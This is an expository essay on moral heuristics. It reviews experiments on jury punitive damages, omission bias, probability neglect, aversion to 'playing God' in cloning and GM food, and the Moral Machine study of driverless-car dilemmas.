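An American jury can order a wrongdoer to pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim. In the 1990s two juries in Alabama heard identical complaints against BMW, which had sold repainted cars without telling the buyers. In *Punitive Damages* (2002), Sunstein, Reid Hastie and three colleagues contrast the verdicts. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other none.

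Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, looked for the source of such differences. They describe the method in a less technical companion paper, *Assessing Punitive Damages* (1997). They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each ten stories in which an injured customer sues a firm. All were told to assume that the firm already owed $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the firm's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. A second rated how severely to punish the firm, on the same scale, and a third set the punitive damages in dollars.

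Different parts of the population ranked the cases in almost the same order. The typical correlation between groups' average punishment ratings was 0.99, whether people were grouped by sex, ethnicity, income or education. Women were slightly more severe than men, by about 0.4 points on the punishment scale.

In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003), the law professor Neal Feigenson points out that such high correlations result partly from averaging over large groups. The punishment rankings of any two individuals correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6. To estimate how much real juries would differ, the researchers drew sets of twelve answers at random and treated the median of each set as a verdict. These simulated juries agreed closely about outrage and punishment, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.89, but their dollar awards correlated at 0.42.

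Kahneman attributed the difference to the scale. People who rate the loudness of noises disagree widely if the scale has no upper limit and nobody tells them what any point on it means. They agree more once they have a reference point, called a modulus. Jurors who set damages have neither an upper limit nor a modulus, so if two juries both rate a firm's conduct as 4 out of 6, one may award $500,000 and the other $10 million.

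Feigenson thinks the researchers overstated how erratic the awards are. A correlation of 0.42 is about as strong as the one between American law students' admission test scores and their first-year grades, and a seven-point scale forces people to agree more than an unlimited one does. Exxon also paid for the study, though the researchers said Exxon bore no responsibility for their analysis or conclusions. But Feigenson accepts that the awards vary widely. In a later experiment, the median award in the five cases with the largest awards was $10 million. One jury in ten awarded $510,000 or less, and one in ten awarded $29 million or more.

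People of every income, age and ethnic group share the outrage behind the dollar awards, although the amounts vary randomly. If outrage is a poor guide to how much to punish, they will all make the same mistake.

Discussion does not seem to reduce it. People who could consult one another made fewer errors about Linda, but groups that discussed punishment became more extreme. In the later experiment, more than 3,000 people recorded their own verdicts and then deliberated in juries of six. Juries moved further in the direction their members already leaned, whether towards light or severe punishment. Dollar awards mostly rose after deliberation. For a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had originally wanted.

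Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, who ran this experiment, suggested that people adjust to the majority, and that whoever argues for a larger sum has an advantage when there is no upper limit. Feigenson adds the more favourable explanation that jurors hear good arguments for punishment that had not occurred to them. It is hard to know how much each explanation contributes without a record of the jurors' discussions.

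### Punishment and the chance of being caught

*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes these findings as attribute substitution. People deciding how much to punish go by how outraged they are, and their outrage ratings closely predict their punishment ratings. This substitution is a mistake only if punishment should depend on something other than outrage.

Economists suggest that it should depend on deterrence. A firm that expects to pay for only some of the harm it does has too little reason to be careful. Courts can correct this by making the firm pay more in the cases that do reach them:

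total damages = harm ÷ probability of detection

Suppose a firm repeatedly causes $100,000 of harm, and victims detect half of the cases and sue. If courts award $200,000 in each of those cases, half as compensation and half as punitive damages, the firm pays an average of $100,000 per harm, which equals the harm done. Sunstein stated the rule differently in 2005 and again in 2024, setting the punitive award at twice the compensatory one. The total award is then $300,000, and the firm pays an average of $150,000 for each $100,000 harm.

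Sunstein and his colleagues tested whether people adjust penalties to the probability of detection. They gave different people the same case with different probabilities, and the awards did not change, even when the researchers drew attention to the probability. In a second experiment, strong majorities disapproved of judges who reduced penalties because detection was likely, and of officials who increased them because it was unlikely.

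Baron and Ritov varied the effect of the penalty when they asked people, including a group of judges, to penalise a company whose vaccine or birth control pill had harmed someone. In one version a higher penalty would lead companies to make safer products, and in the other it would probably lead the company to stop selling the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Most people set the same penalty in both versions, and Baron reported that most did not seem to notice the question of incentives. In another study, people preferred making a company clean up its own harmless waste to having the same money spent on far more dangerous waste from a company that no longer existed.

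These are errors under Sunstein's weak consequentialism, which makes a law's effects relevant. The main alternative is retribution. According to Sunstein and colleagues, someone who injures another person deliberately, or with gross negligence, acts as if that person did not matter, and punishment expresses the community's rejection of that view. Being hard to detect does not make a fraud more insulting to its victims, so the probability of detection is irrelevant to retribution. Feigenson mainly criticises the jury research for treating deterrence as the standard and ignoring retribution, which is also a recognised purpose of punitive damages.

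The experiments differ in how strongly they suggest that participants made errors. Participants who did not notice that a penalty would drive a useful product off the market had not weighed retribution against safety, so attribute substitution describes their judgments well. It does not describe the judgments of participants who considered whether penalties should vary with the probability of detection and said no. They answered the question the researchers asked, and many philosophers of punishment would defend their answer.

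Sunstein has another argument that a believer in retribution can accept. He holds that when people are outraged by a wrong, they judge it against others of the same kind. They may then punish one kind of wrong much more severely than another, in a pattern they would reject if they saw the penalties side by side. Retribution is supposed to be proportional, so this would be an error by its own standard.

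### Firms that weigh cost against lives

Outrage can also lead people to punish careful behaviour. A car company that weighs the cost of a safety improvement against the number of lives it would save, and decides against it, will anger a jury more than a company that took the same risk without calculating. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found this pattern in experiments with potential jurors, even when the firm had put a high value on each life.

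Another of his experiments concerned an airline that declined to repair a cargo door for $2,000. Participants read one of four versions.

| Chance of an accident | Loss if it happened | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $15,000 in property | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.5 million in property | $1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 million, with 29 deaths | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 billion, with 290 deaths | $1,500 |

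The repair always cost more than the expected loss. The airline was therefore not negligent by the usual economic test, and punitive damages require something worse than negligence. Yet 84% of participants awarded punitive damages. The share was between 74% and 78% when the accident destroyed only property, and about 95% when it killed people.

Feigenson, who reviews the experiment, thinks the participants may have had a defensible standard. They may have believed that a firm should prevent a foreseeable accident unless the cost is far greater than the risk, and the $2,000 cost was only slightly more than the $1,500 risk. About 30% of a group of judges also awarded punitive damages, including 69% of those who read of 290 deaths. Feigenson argues that if so many judges depart from the economic test, it may not be the right one for these cases.

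Sunstein's explanation is that people apply a sound rule, "do not knowingly cause a human death", outside its proper range. Governments that build roads know that people will die on them, and few people think this makes road-building wrong. When a company's cost-benefit analysis records the expected deaths, the company appears to have chosen them. He illustrates this with two companies that each sell a product to ten million people and could remove its danger for $100 million. Company A knows that its product will kill ten customers, while Company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Sunstein predicted that people would punish Company A more severely, but he had collected no data.

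The two companies are almost exactly alike. A one-in-a-million risk to ten million people means ten expected deaths. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000, so Company B can be nearly as sure as Company A that its product will kill someone. People who judge the companies differently are probably responding to the description, as in the experiments on wording.

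The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues see this kind of anger as a defence of values. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with money is a violation. For example, someone who puts a price on a friendship has misunderstood what it is to be a friend. In their experiments, people responded with moral outrage to proposals to trade such values for money. Their theory also predicts that outrage increases the longer a decision-maker considers the trade, even if they reject it. On this account, people who are angry at a company for putting a price on lives are defending the belief that lives have no price.

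Every safety decision, however, involves a limit on spending, whether or not anyone writes it down. If angry juries punish only the companies that estimate deaths, companies have a reason not to find out how dangerous their products are. People who care about the lives at stake should object to that result, whatever they think about pricing lives. Tetlock and colleagues also note that people's choices may contradict their claim that a value is infinite.

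Sunstein makes a similar charge against the political theorist Michael Sandel, who objects to tradable pollution permits because they remove the stigma from pollution. Sunstein thinks Sandel has extended a rule against selling permission to do wrong, which is right for assault, to an activity that society wants to reduce but not eliminate. Sunstein does not consider pollution wrong in itself, so the two disagree about what counts as wrongdoing, not about whether Sandel has reasoned badly.

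### Airbags that can kill

People are especially angry when someone they trusted harms them. They favour harsher punishment for a security guard who robs the shop he protects than for an ordinary thief. The harsher punishment is easy to defend, because the guard has also damaged the owner's ability to trust other guards.

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found that people extend this attitude to products. In 2003 they asked participants to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, a driver with the first car's airbag had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. A driver with the second car's airbag had a 1% chance of dying from the impact and a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag.

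Koehler and Gershoff asked participants to choose between two cars. In 10,000 serious crashes, the first car would lead to 200 deaths and the second to 101, one of them caused by the airbag. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car. They had not misunderstood the numbers, because people chose the smaller risk when offered 2% or 1.01% with no betrayal involved. Koehler and Gershoff also ran similar studies with vaccines and smoke alarms.

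The benchmark here is much less controversial than in the punishment studies, because people buy airbags to survive crashes. These participants nearly doubled their risk of death to avoid one particular way of dying. Sunstein thinks they applied the rule "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust" to an object that cannot betray anyone.

Koehler and Gershoff disagree with his reading of their experiment. They argue that a death caused by a safety device also harms people other than the driver. It can make family and friends deeply mistrust car manufacturers and government safety agencies, and make people feel more vulnerable in general. In another of their studies, people's negative feelings about an exploding airbag were linked to a sense that the social order had broken down. If betrayal does this much extra harm, they say, it is unfair to judge the choice by the number of deaths alone.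 They concede that avoiding betrayal at any cost would be unreasonable.

This defence works only if the additional harm is very large. To prevent one death by airbag, the participants accepted about a hundred more deaths from impact, and those deaths also leave grieving families. The participants were choosing a car for themselves, and one driver's purchase does little to protect public trust in manufacturers. A simpler defence is that they found death by airbag so horrible that they would accept a higher risk of dying to avoid it. In that case they made no mistake about their own preferences, but, as Sunstein recognised, the choice is a matter of taste and not a moral judgment. He suggested a purer test in which people choose safety devices for friends or relatives, and he expected much the same results.

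### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Vaccines raise the same problem as airbags, because a vaccine can occasionally cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In 1990 Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Ritov and Baron asked how high the risk of death from the vaccine could be before people would refuse to vaccinate their own child.

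The flu would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, so someone who only wanted the child to live would accept any vaccine risk below that. Many people set a much lower limit, and the average among those who were reluctant was about 5 in 10,000. Someone with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 7 children in 10,000, even though the flu would kill more, which is an example of omission bias. Some participants said they would be responsible for a death the vaccine caused but not for one that followed from leaving the child unvaccinated.

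In 2003 Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argued that such studies had not shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. When they set the risks of the disease and the vaccine equal, clear majorities of students and other adults chose to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb attributed some of the earlier results to how researchers had asked the question. In the flu problem, for instance, nobody has a good reason to name a limit above 10, so careless answers can only lower the average. They found that people mostly tried to avoid the decision they expected to regret, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

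The wider evidence supports an omission bias, though its size is quite uncertain. In 2022 Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman published a preregistered meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles. The pooled effect was 0.45, on a scale nearly identical to Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger in judgments of wrongness and blame than in decisions about what to do, which may help explain why the vaccination results were disputed. There were some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

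Sunstein gives two reasons why harmful acts usually deserve more blame than harmful omissions. A murderer wants the victim to die and usually makes death certain, while a bystander who fails to rescue a drowning person may do neither. Sunstein thinks people also apply the distinction where neither reason holds. His example is American constitutional law, which gives patients a right to refuse life-sustaining equipment but no right to a doctor's help in dying. He sees no morally relevant difference between the two.

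Many people would reply that what someone does matters in itself. On this view, each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, and a doctor who gives a lethal injection is responsible for the death in a way that a doctor who withdraws treatment is not. The experiments do not refute this view, which may be right even if most people who act on it cannot explain it.

This defence fits the vaccination case poorly, however. The parent wants the child to live either way, and the child bears both risks. A bystander may have no duty to a stranger, but a parent has a duty to protect the child, so not vaccinating is more than standing aside. A child who could choose would presumably want the smaller risk of death. Real parents may still have good reasons to hesitate, because they lack exact figures and may doubt the ones they see. Refusing because of such doubts would not be omission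 bias.

### Neglected probability

People in the airbag study understood the probabilities and still chose the worse option. In other studies, people hardly responded to probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in 2001 that this happens when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For a possible loss of $20, the corresponding answers were $1 and $18, so probability made much more difference when only money was at stake.

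In another of their experiments, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they were certain to receive their choice, 70% took the money, but when they had only a 1% chance of receiving it, 65% chose the kiss. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, ran this one with thousands of participants and did not find the reversal. The small difference that remained was in the opposite direction. The failed replication does not directly concern the shock experiment, but it weakens the general claim that feelings make people ignore probability.

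Sunstein named the effect "probability neglect" in 2002 and tested it with law students. He asked how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water when it created a risk of cancer. When the cancer was described plainly, the average answer rose from about $70 for a risk of one in a million to about $190 for a risk of one in 100,000. When the description emphasized how painful the cancer was, the average rose from about $130 to about $240.

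For sums that are small compared with a person's income, payments should be roughly proportional to risk. A risk of one in 100,000 is equivalent to ten separate risks of one in a million, so someone who would pay $70 to remove one of the smaller risks should pay about $700 to remove the larger one. When the description was plain, the students paid less than three times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, and when it was vivid, they paid less than twice as much. They responded to the probability, but much too weakly. Because the response was weak even with the plain description, part of the problem may be that people find it hard to grasp the difference between two very small numbers.

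Fear can justify some of this behaviour. Worrying about a shock is unpleasant, and someone may worry nearly as much about a 1% chance as about a near certainty. A payment of $7 then buys relief from worry as well as protection from the shock. This makes sense for people spending their own money, but it is a weaker justification for a law that spends public money on a tiny, vivid risk. The same money might save more people from a less vivid risk, and those people would lose more by dying than others would gain in peace of mind.

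In Viscusi's airline experiment, the expected loss was the same in every version, yet more people punished the airline when the accident was less likely but worse. They may have focused on the 290 deaths and given little thought to the one-in-a-million chance. But the versions with the lowest probabilities were also the only ones in which anyone died, so the experiment cannot separate neglect of probability from the belief that a company should take more care with lives than with luggage.

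## Surveys and experiments on naturalness and playing God

Sunstein's list of moral heuristics also includes "do not play God", which he thought each society interprets in its own way, and the closely related "do not tamper with nature", which influences judgments even in secular societies. He thought such rules partly explained public hostility to genetically modified food and human cloning. He was less confident in their value than in that of a rule like "do not knowingly cause a human death". He said it was unclear whether the rule against tampering with human reproduction works well but clear that it misfires, which is an odd description of a heuristic, since heuristics are supposed to work most of the time.

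### Repugnance at human cloning

After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep named Dolly, opinion polls showed overwhelming opposition to cloning people. The American bioethicist Leon Kass treated the public's revulsion as evidence that cloning is wrong. He argued that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a deep wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) found it unsurprising that most people cannot say why they reject cloning. He conceded that repugnance by itself is "not an argument" (quoted in Commonweal).

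Sunstein thought Kass was celebrating a heuristic. Kass's essay describes crowds of look-alikes, the arrogance of Frankenstein and "man playing God". Sunstein argued that such images come to mind easily and that people judge whether cloning is wrong by its resemblance to them. But he took no position on whether human cloning is defensible, so he had no benchmark for showing that repugnance at cloning is mistaken. He could show only that people might feel it whether or not cloning is wrong.

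Kass anticipated this kind of doubt. He argued that our revulsion at incest, cannibalism and murder is not suspect just because we cannot fully justify it. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can easily say what is wrong with murder. A moral judgment has to rest on repugnance alone only when people lack such reasons.

Kass also denied that cloning repels people because it is strange or new. Psychologists have since tested whether novelty makes a scientific practice seem worse.

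### Products that differ only in origin

The psychologist Paul Rozin found that people prefer natural water to processed water even when the two are chemically identical. He also reported that people overestimate the cancer risk from pesticides and underestimate the risk from natural carcinogens. Better information could correct the factual mistake about pesticides, but someone who prefers natural water while accepting that the two kinds are identical has no factual mistake to correct.

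The preference may still be rational. Many people would rather own an original painting than a perfect copy, and few would call them confused. Rozin concluded that people judge how natural something is more by the process that produced it than by what it contains, and a person may care about the process. But choosing a drink, like choosing an airbag, is mostly a matter of taste. The preference becomes a moral matter when people want to stop others from making or eating something.

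### Opposition "no matter how great the benefits"

Genetically modified (GM) food provides a better test because scientists broadly agree that it is no more dangerous than other food. In a 2015 survey, 88% of members of a large American scientific association thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked whether the public's opposition depends on beliefs about risk at all. They surveyed Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income, asking whether they agreed with statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. One statement was "I do not oppose this", and another called for a ban no matter how large the benefits or how small the risks.

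Of the 803 people who answered consistently, 64% opposed genetic engineering. Among these opponents, 71% said it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits, and Scott and colleagues called them absolutists. Absolutists' disgust at stories about people eating GM food averaged 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents would not be influenced by arguments about risks and benefits.

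Their evidence that arguments fail to persuade is thin. In a pilot study with 355 online participants, some people rated ten arguments for GM food before answering the questions, and others rated them afterwards. Absolutists made up 29% of the first group and 35% of the second. The difference was not statistically significant, but if the groups were about equal in size, the true reduction could be as large as about 16 points.

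Perceived risk also predicted support for legal restrictions much better than disgust did. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data and found the same even among the absolutists, for whom disgust was not a significant predictor once perceived risk and anger were included. They suggest that absolutists cannot imagine GM food being beneficial. Most people would say that child prostitution should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits, yet they oppose it because it harms children.

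Gray and Schein claim that perceived harm accounts for 30 times as much variation as disgust. They seem to have squared the regression coefficients, which gives shares of variation only when the predictors are unrelated, and here they overlap. The survey team replied the same year in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. Neither side's correlations can show whether people oppose GM food because they think it dangerous, or think it dangerous because they already oppose it.

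In *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?*, another team reports five studies in which most apparent absolutists either misunderstood the survey question or could not validly answer it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell to near zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it there.

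The original survey shows some signs of the same problem. Another 56 people agreed both that they did not oppose genetic engineering and that it should be prohibited no matter what. Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and about 77% of the opponents of those methods chose the absolute answer, about the same share as for GM food. Perhaps people who strongly oppose something tend to agree with the most strongly worded statement against it. But the screening could also have removed too many people, if some of them refused to imagine safe GM food because their objection had nothing to do with safety.

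*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food in the United States* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) reports on nationally representative samples from three countries, with 1,599 people in all. Among opponents of GM food, 81% in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France said they would prohibit it regardless of the consequences. They were also less willing to eat it and more willing to campaign against it than other opponents, so the answer does identify a group with stronger convictions. It is harder to learn from their self-reports what they would do if they no longer doubted that GM food was safe.

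### Measuring aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, describe their work as the first systematic study of this aversion. In one of their online studies of Americans, 82 people rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another 82 rated how morally acceptable each procedure was. The second group tended to find a procedure less acceptable the more the first group saw it as playing God (a correlation of −0.50 across the 19 procedures).

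The correlation also appeared outside reproduction and food. Among 365 people, those who thought autonomous military drones involved playing God tended to find them less acceptable (a correlation of −0.25). The correlation was −0.45 for GM organisms and −0.43 for childhood vaccination.

These numbers do not show that people condemn the technology because they apply a rule against playing God. "Playing God" is already a criticism, and people may use it for whatever they condemn on other grounds. One definition that Waytz and Young gave participants included interfering "in matters regarded as beyond the (appropriate) sphere of human influence", so asking whether a practice fits it comes close to asking whether the practice is wrong. Waytz and Young accept that the causation could run in both directions.

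Their pilot study does show that Sunstein's two rules differ. Participants thought that company bosses who conspire to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, and that drivers whose cars emit carbon monoxide were tampering with nature but not playing God. The philosopher Mizrahi likewise argues, in *How to Play the “Playing God” Card*, that it is too narrow to read "playing God" only as a warning not to interfere with nature.

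Waytz and Young also asked people to divide 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. One supported "golden rice", a crop genetically modified to supply the vitamin, and participants read that this was the better approach. People with a stronger general aversion to playing God still gave relatively less to the rice charity. But the aversion explained less than 2% of the variation in donations, and the relationship was no longer significant after adjustment for politics, religiosity and belief in God.

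Their experiments on novelty are more informative. They told 494 people about an established scientific practice with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. On a seven-point scale of moral acceptability, the safer new practice averaged 5.08 and the riskier old one 5.26. Waytz and Young report this as d = 0.32, but the difference is only about 0.11 standard deviations of the ratings.

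They repeated the experiment with 903 people and added a legal practice for comparison. Participants again rated the new scientific practice slightly less acceptable than the established one (4.98 against 5.21), but they preferred a new way of sentencing drug offenders to the established one (4.96 against 4.70). So a general dislike of change does not explain the result. The lower rating for the new scientific practice counts against Kass's claim that novelty plays no part in such reactions, though the effect is far too small to account for the revulsion at cloning.

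### In vitro fertilisation

Sunstein used in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as an example of tampering that people get used to. Critics denounced the birth of the first IVF baby in 1978, according to Orbiter's *Halting Progress or Being Moral?* Two decades later, Kass counted more than 200 assisted-reproduction clinics in the United States. He had argued in 1972 that making babies without sex would weaken the support that biological parenthood gives to marriage. In his later essay on cloning, he complained that nobody could any longer say such things without embarrassment.

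The Müller-Lyer illusion does not fade with familiarity in this way. If IVF once seemed wrong to most people and no longer does, that first impression was not an illusion of the same kind. The impression may not have faded in any individual, since much of the change could come from younger people who grew up with IVF and never found it strange. Finding out would require a study that followed the same people over time.

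The change has several possible explanations that do not assume the early critics were wrong. Nobody in 1978 knew how IVF children would fare, so the first reaction may have been sensible caution, and the births that followed gave people good reason to worry less. Kass saw the change as a loss. He wrote that jokes, films and new reproductive practices had "softened up" the public to cloning, and quoted Dostoevsky's murderer Raskolnikov, who observes that man gets used to everything. People get used to cruelty as well as to harmless novelties, so the fading of a moral reaction does not show that the reaction was mistaken.

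Waytz and Young tried a small version of this process in the laboratory. They asked people to write about a time when they or someone else had played God or, for comparison, about cooking a meal. Everyone then rated the 19 scientific procedures. Those who had written about playing God found them slightly more acceptable (4.06 and 4.04 against 3.82). Their examples included giving birth, running a small business and choosing which garden insects to kill, none of which gave them evidence that cloning is safe. The researchers excluded 147 of the 890 participants, who said they could not write an example. Few of these can have been in the cooking group, so the exclusions may have made the groups differ. Waytz and Young checked for this and found that it did not explain the result.

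If familiarity alone makes people more accepting of a practice, moral judgments collected in one decade partly reflect what was new at the time. A model trained on them would learn to rate new practices as wrong, along with practices that really were wrong.

### Unknown risk, a misfiring rule or a value

People may be suspicious of the unnatural because they associate it with unknown risks, in which case their suspicion resembles caution. They may be applying a rule in cases where the reasons for it don't hold, as Sunstein believed. Or they may value nature, or humility towards it, for its own sake. These explanations predict different behaviour.

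| Situation | Stand-in for unknown risk | Misfiring rule | Value in its own right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person becomes convinced that a technology is safe | The objection disappears | It still feels wrong, but the person disowns the feeling | The person still objects and stands by the objection |
| A person chooses between a natural product and an identical synthetic one | No preference | A preference the person cannot defend | A preference the person defends by the product's origin |
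| A technology becomes familiar, with no new evidence about safety | The objection remains | The feeling fades | The objection remains, and any fading seems a loss |

The strongest evidence for the unknown-risk explanation is that most opponents of GM food would welcome it in a world where it was safe and useful. In *What lies beneath?*, Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017) found that absolute opposition to GM food is associated with a tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange events, but not with a tendency to feel disgust once the two are measured separately. Someone who finds strange things creepy is presumably reacting to a possible threat. Even the preference for riskier old practices over safer new ones fits this explanation. Participants knew that the new procedure reduced the known risks, but a new procedure may have undiscovered risks, which are more alarming in medicine than in sentencing.

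Unknown risk does not explain everything, since water identical to natural water has no hidden dangers that natural water lacks. In Scott and colleagues' survey, people who felt more connected to nature also supported more restrictions on GM food, even after adjustment for perceived risk. This relationship was about as weak as the one with disgust. Inbar, Scott and Rozin also reported in a 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that opposition responds specifically to arguments that address the moral objection, which would be surprising if people were worried only about safety.

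Some philosophers defend the objection as a value. Simons (2022), in *Playing God*, describes how Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas oppose genetic engineering because it threatens humility or autonomy, whatever its effects on health. Comstock, in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, denies that genetically modifying crops is wrong in itself and finds some merit only in objections based on harm. Sandel and Habermas have considered the question and answered it, so attribute substitution does not describe their reasoning. Calling their view an illusion would require an argument that humility and autonomy do not matter in the way they think.

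One way to tell the explanations apart is to ask what would end a person's objection. In 1997 a presidential commission called human cloning morally unacceptable "at this time" and recommended banning the creation of cloned children for three to five years, whereas Kass wanted a ban with no time limit. A temporary ban suits an objection that better information could remove, and there was still much to learn, since scientists had transferred 277 nuclei to produce one cloned lamb.

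Public condemnation usually mixes these concerns. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them less susceptible to HIV. Nautilus presents him as a scientist condemned for playing God, but he had also violated norms of transparency and oversight, which someone indifferent to naturalness could condemn.

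The objection should fade with familiarity alone only if it comes from a misfiring rule, and history has not provided a clean test. IVF became familiar while evidence about its safety accumulated. GM food has long been common, and *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to Genetically Modified Foods* (Hingston and Noseworthy, 2018) puts the share of American processed food that contains GM ingredients at about 70%. Yet opposition has persisted, perhaps because many people do not know they are eating it.

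## The Moral Machine data on driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website that a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, attracted 2.3 million people, whereas most of the experiments described so far involved between a few dozen and a few thousand. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made on the site up to December 2017. Each decision concerns a driverless car whose brakes have failed and which will kill somebody whatever it does. Other researchers have used the data to build a system that makes such decisions automatically, and that system could reproduce an error that most visitors shared.

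### How the website measures a preference

Each dilemma consists of two pictures, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. Each outcome spares one group of one to five characters and kills the other. The characters come from a set of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, an old man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors click the outcome they prefer. They cannot answer that a difference between the groups should not count.

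A session has 13 dilemmas. The software generates one entirely at random and devotes two to each of six contrasts: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against unfit, and high status against low. In every dilemma it also randomises three other attributes, for a total of nine: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

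Because the other attributes vary at random, their influence roughly cancels out over millions of dilemmas. The researchers can then measure the effect of one attribute by comparing how often visitors spared characters with and without it:

effect of age = P(young characters spared) − P(old characters spared)

The result for age was 0.49. If one group in each of these dilemmas is young and the other old, visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time. That average doesn't show how many visitors cared about age, because it would be the same if every visitor spared the young in about three dilemmas out of four or if 49% always spared them and the other 51% ignored age.

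The other two strongest preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Visitors moderately preferred to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. Their preferences for women and fit people were weaker, and their weakest were for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Among individual characters, they were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

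Awad and colleagues found the same effects regardless of where a dilemma came in the session. This is compatible with the order effects in trolley experiments, where everyone in a group judged the same harsh case first. Moral Machine visitors saw different random sequences, so any influence of one dilemma on the next would mostly have cancelled out.

### Countries and visitors

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference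 for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women.

People in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were harsher on those who crossed illegally. These patterns suggest that visitors were not clicking at random, but people would not necessarily defend a preference that reflects their society.

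The visitors chose to take part, and most of those who described themselves were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college; only 27% were women. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the US population by sex, age, income and education, only the small preference between pedestrians and passengers changed in direction or rank. Reweighting could not correct for any special interest the visitors had in driverless cars. Still, none of the six personal characteristics the researchers examined (sex, age, income, education, politics and religion) reversed a preference, and both men and women preferred to spare women.

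### An option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the website had created some of these preferences by forcing people to choose. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program driverless cars, with a separate question for each attribute. Some participants had to choose which group the car should kill. Others could also choose to have the car treat both groups' lives equally.

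When participants had to choose between saving women and saving men, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. A forced choice reveals even a slight preference. Someone with no other basis for choosing may follow a convention like "women and children first" without thinking that a car should.

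In a reply published with the critique, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, although "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described it just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second experiment, whose third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half the questions, this wording reduced the share who chose equality by 16 to 27 percentage points. For age, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%.

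Wording matters, as it does in the trolley cases, but it does not remove the preference for treating people equally. With the harsher wording, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% to ignore fitness and 84.7% to ignore status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare those obeying the law.

Awad and colleagues also pointed out that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in their own choices. If millions had, the website would have found no effect of age. If some visitors ignored age, the measured effect would be largest when all the others always spared the young, and it would then equal the others' share of visitors. If 77.3% of visitors had ignored age, the effect could not have exceeded 0.23, and if 61.1% had, it could not have exceeded 0.39. The actual effect was 0.49. Either Moral Machine visitors cared more about age than Bigman and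 Gray's participants, or many people who would tell a car to ignore age do not ignore it themselves when they see a picture of a child.

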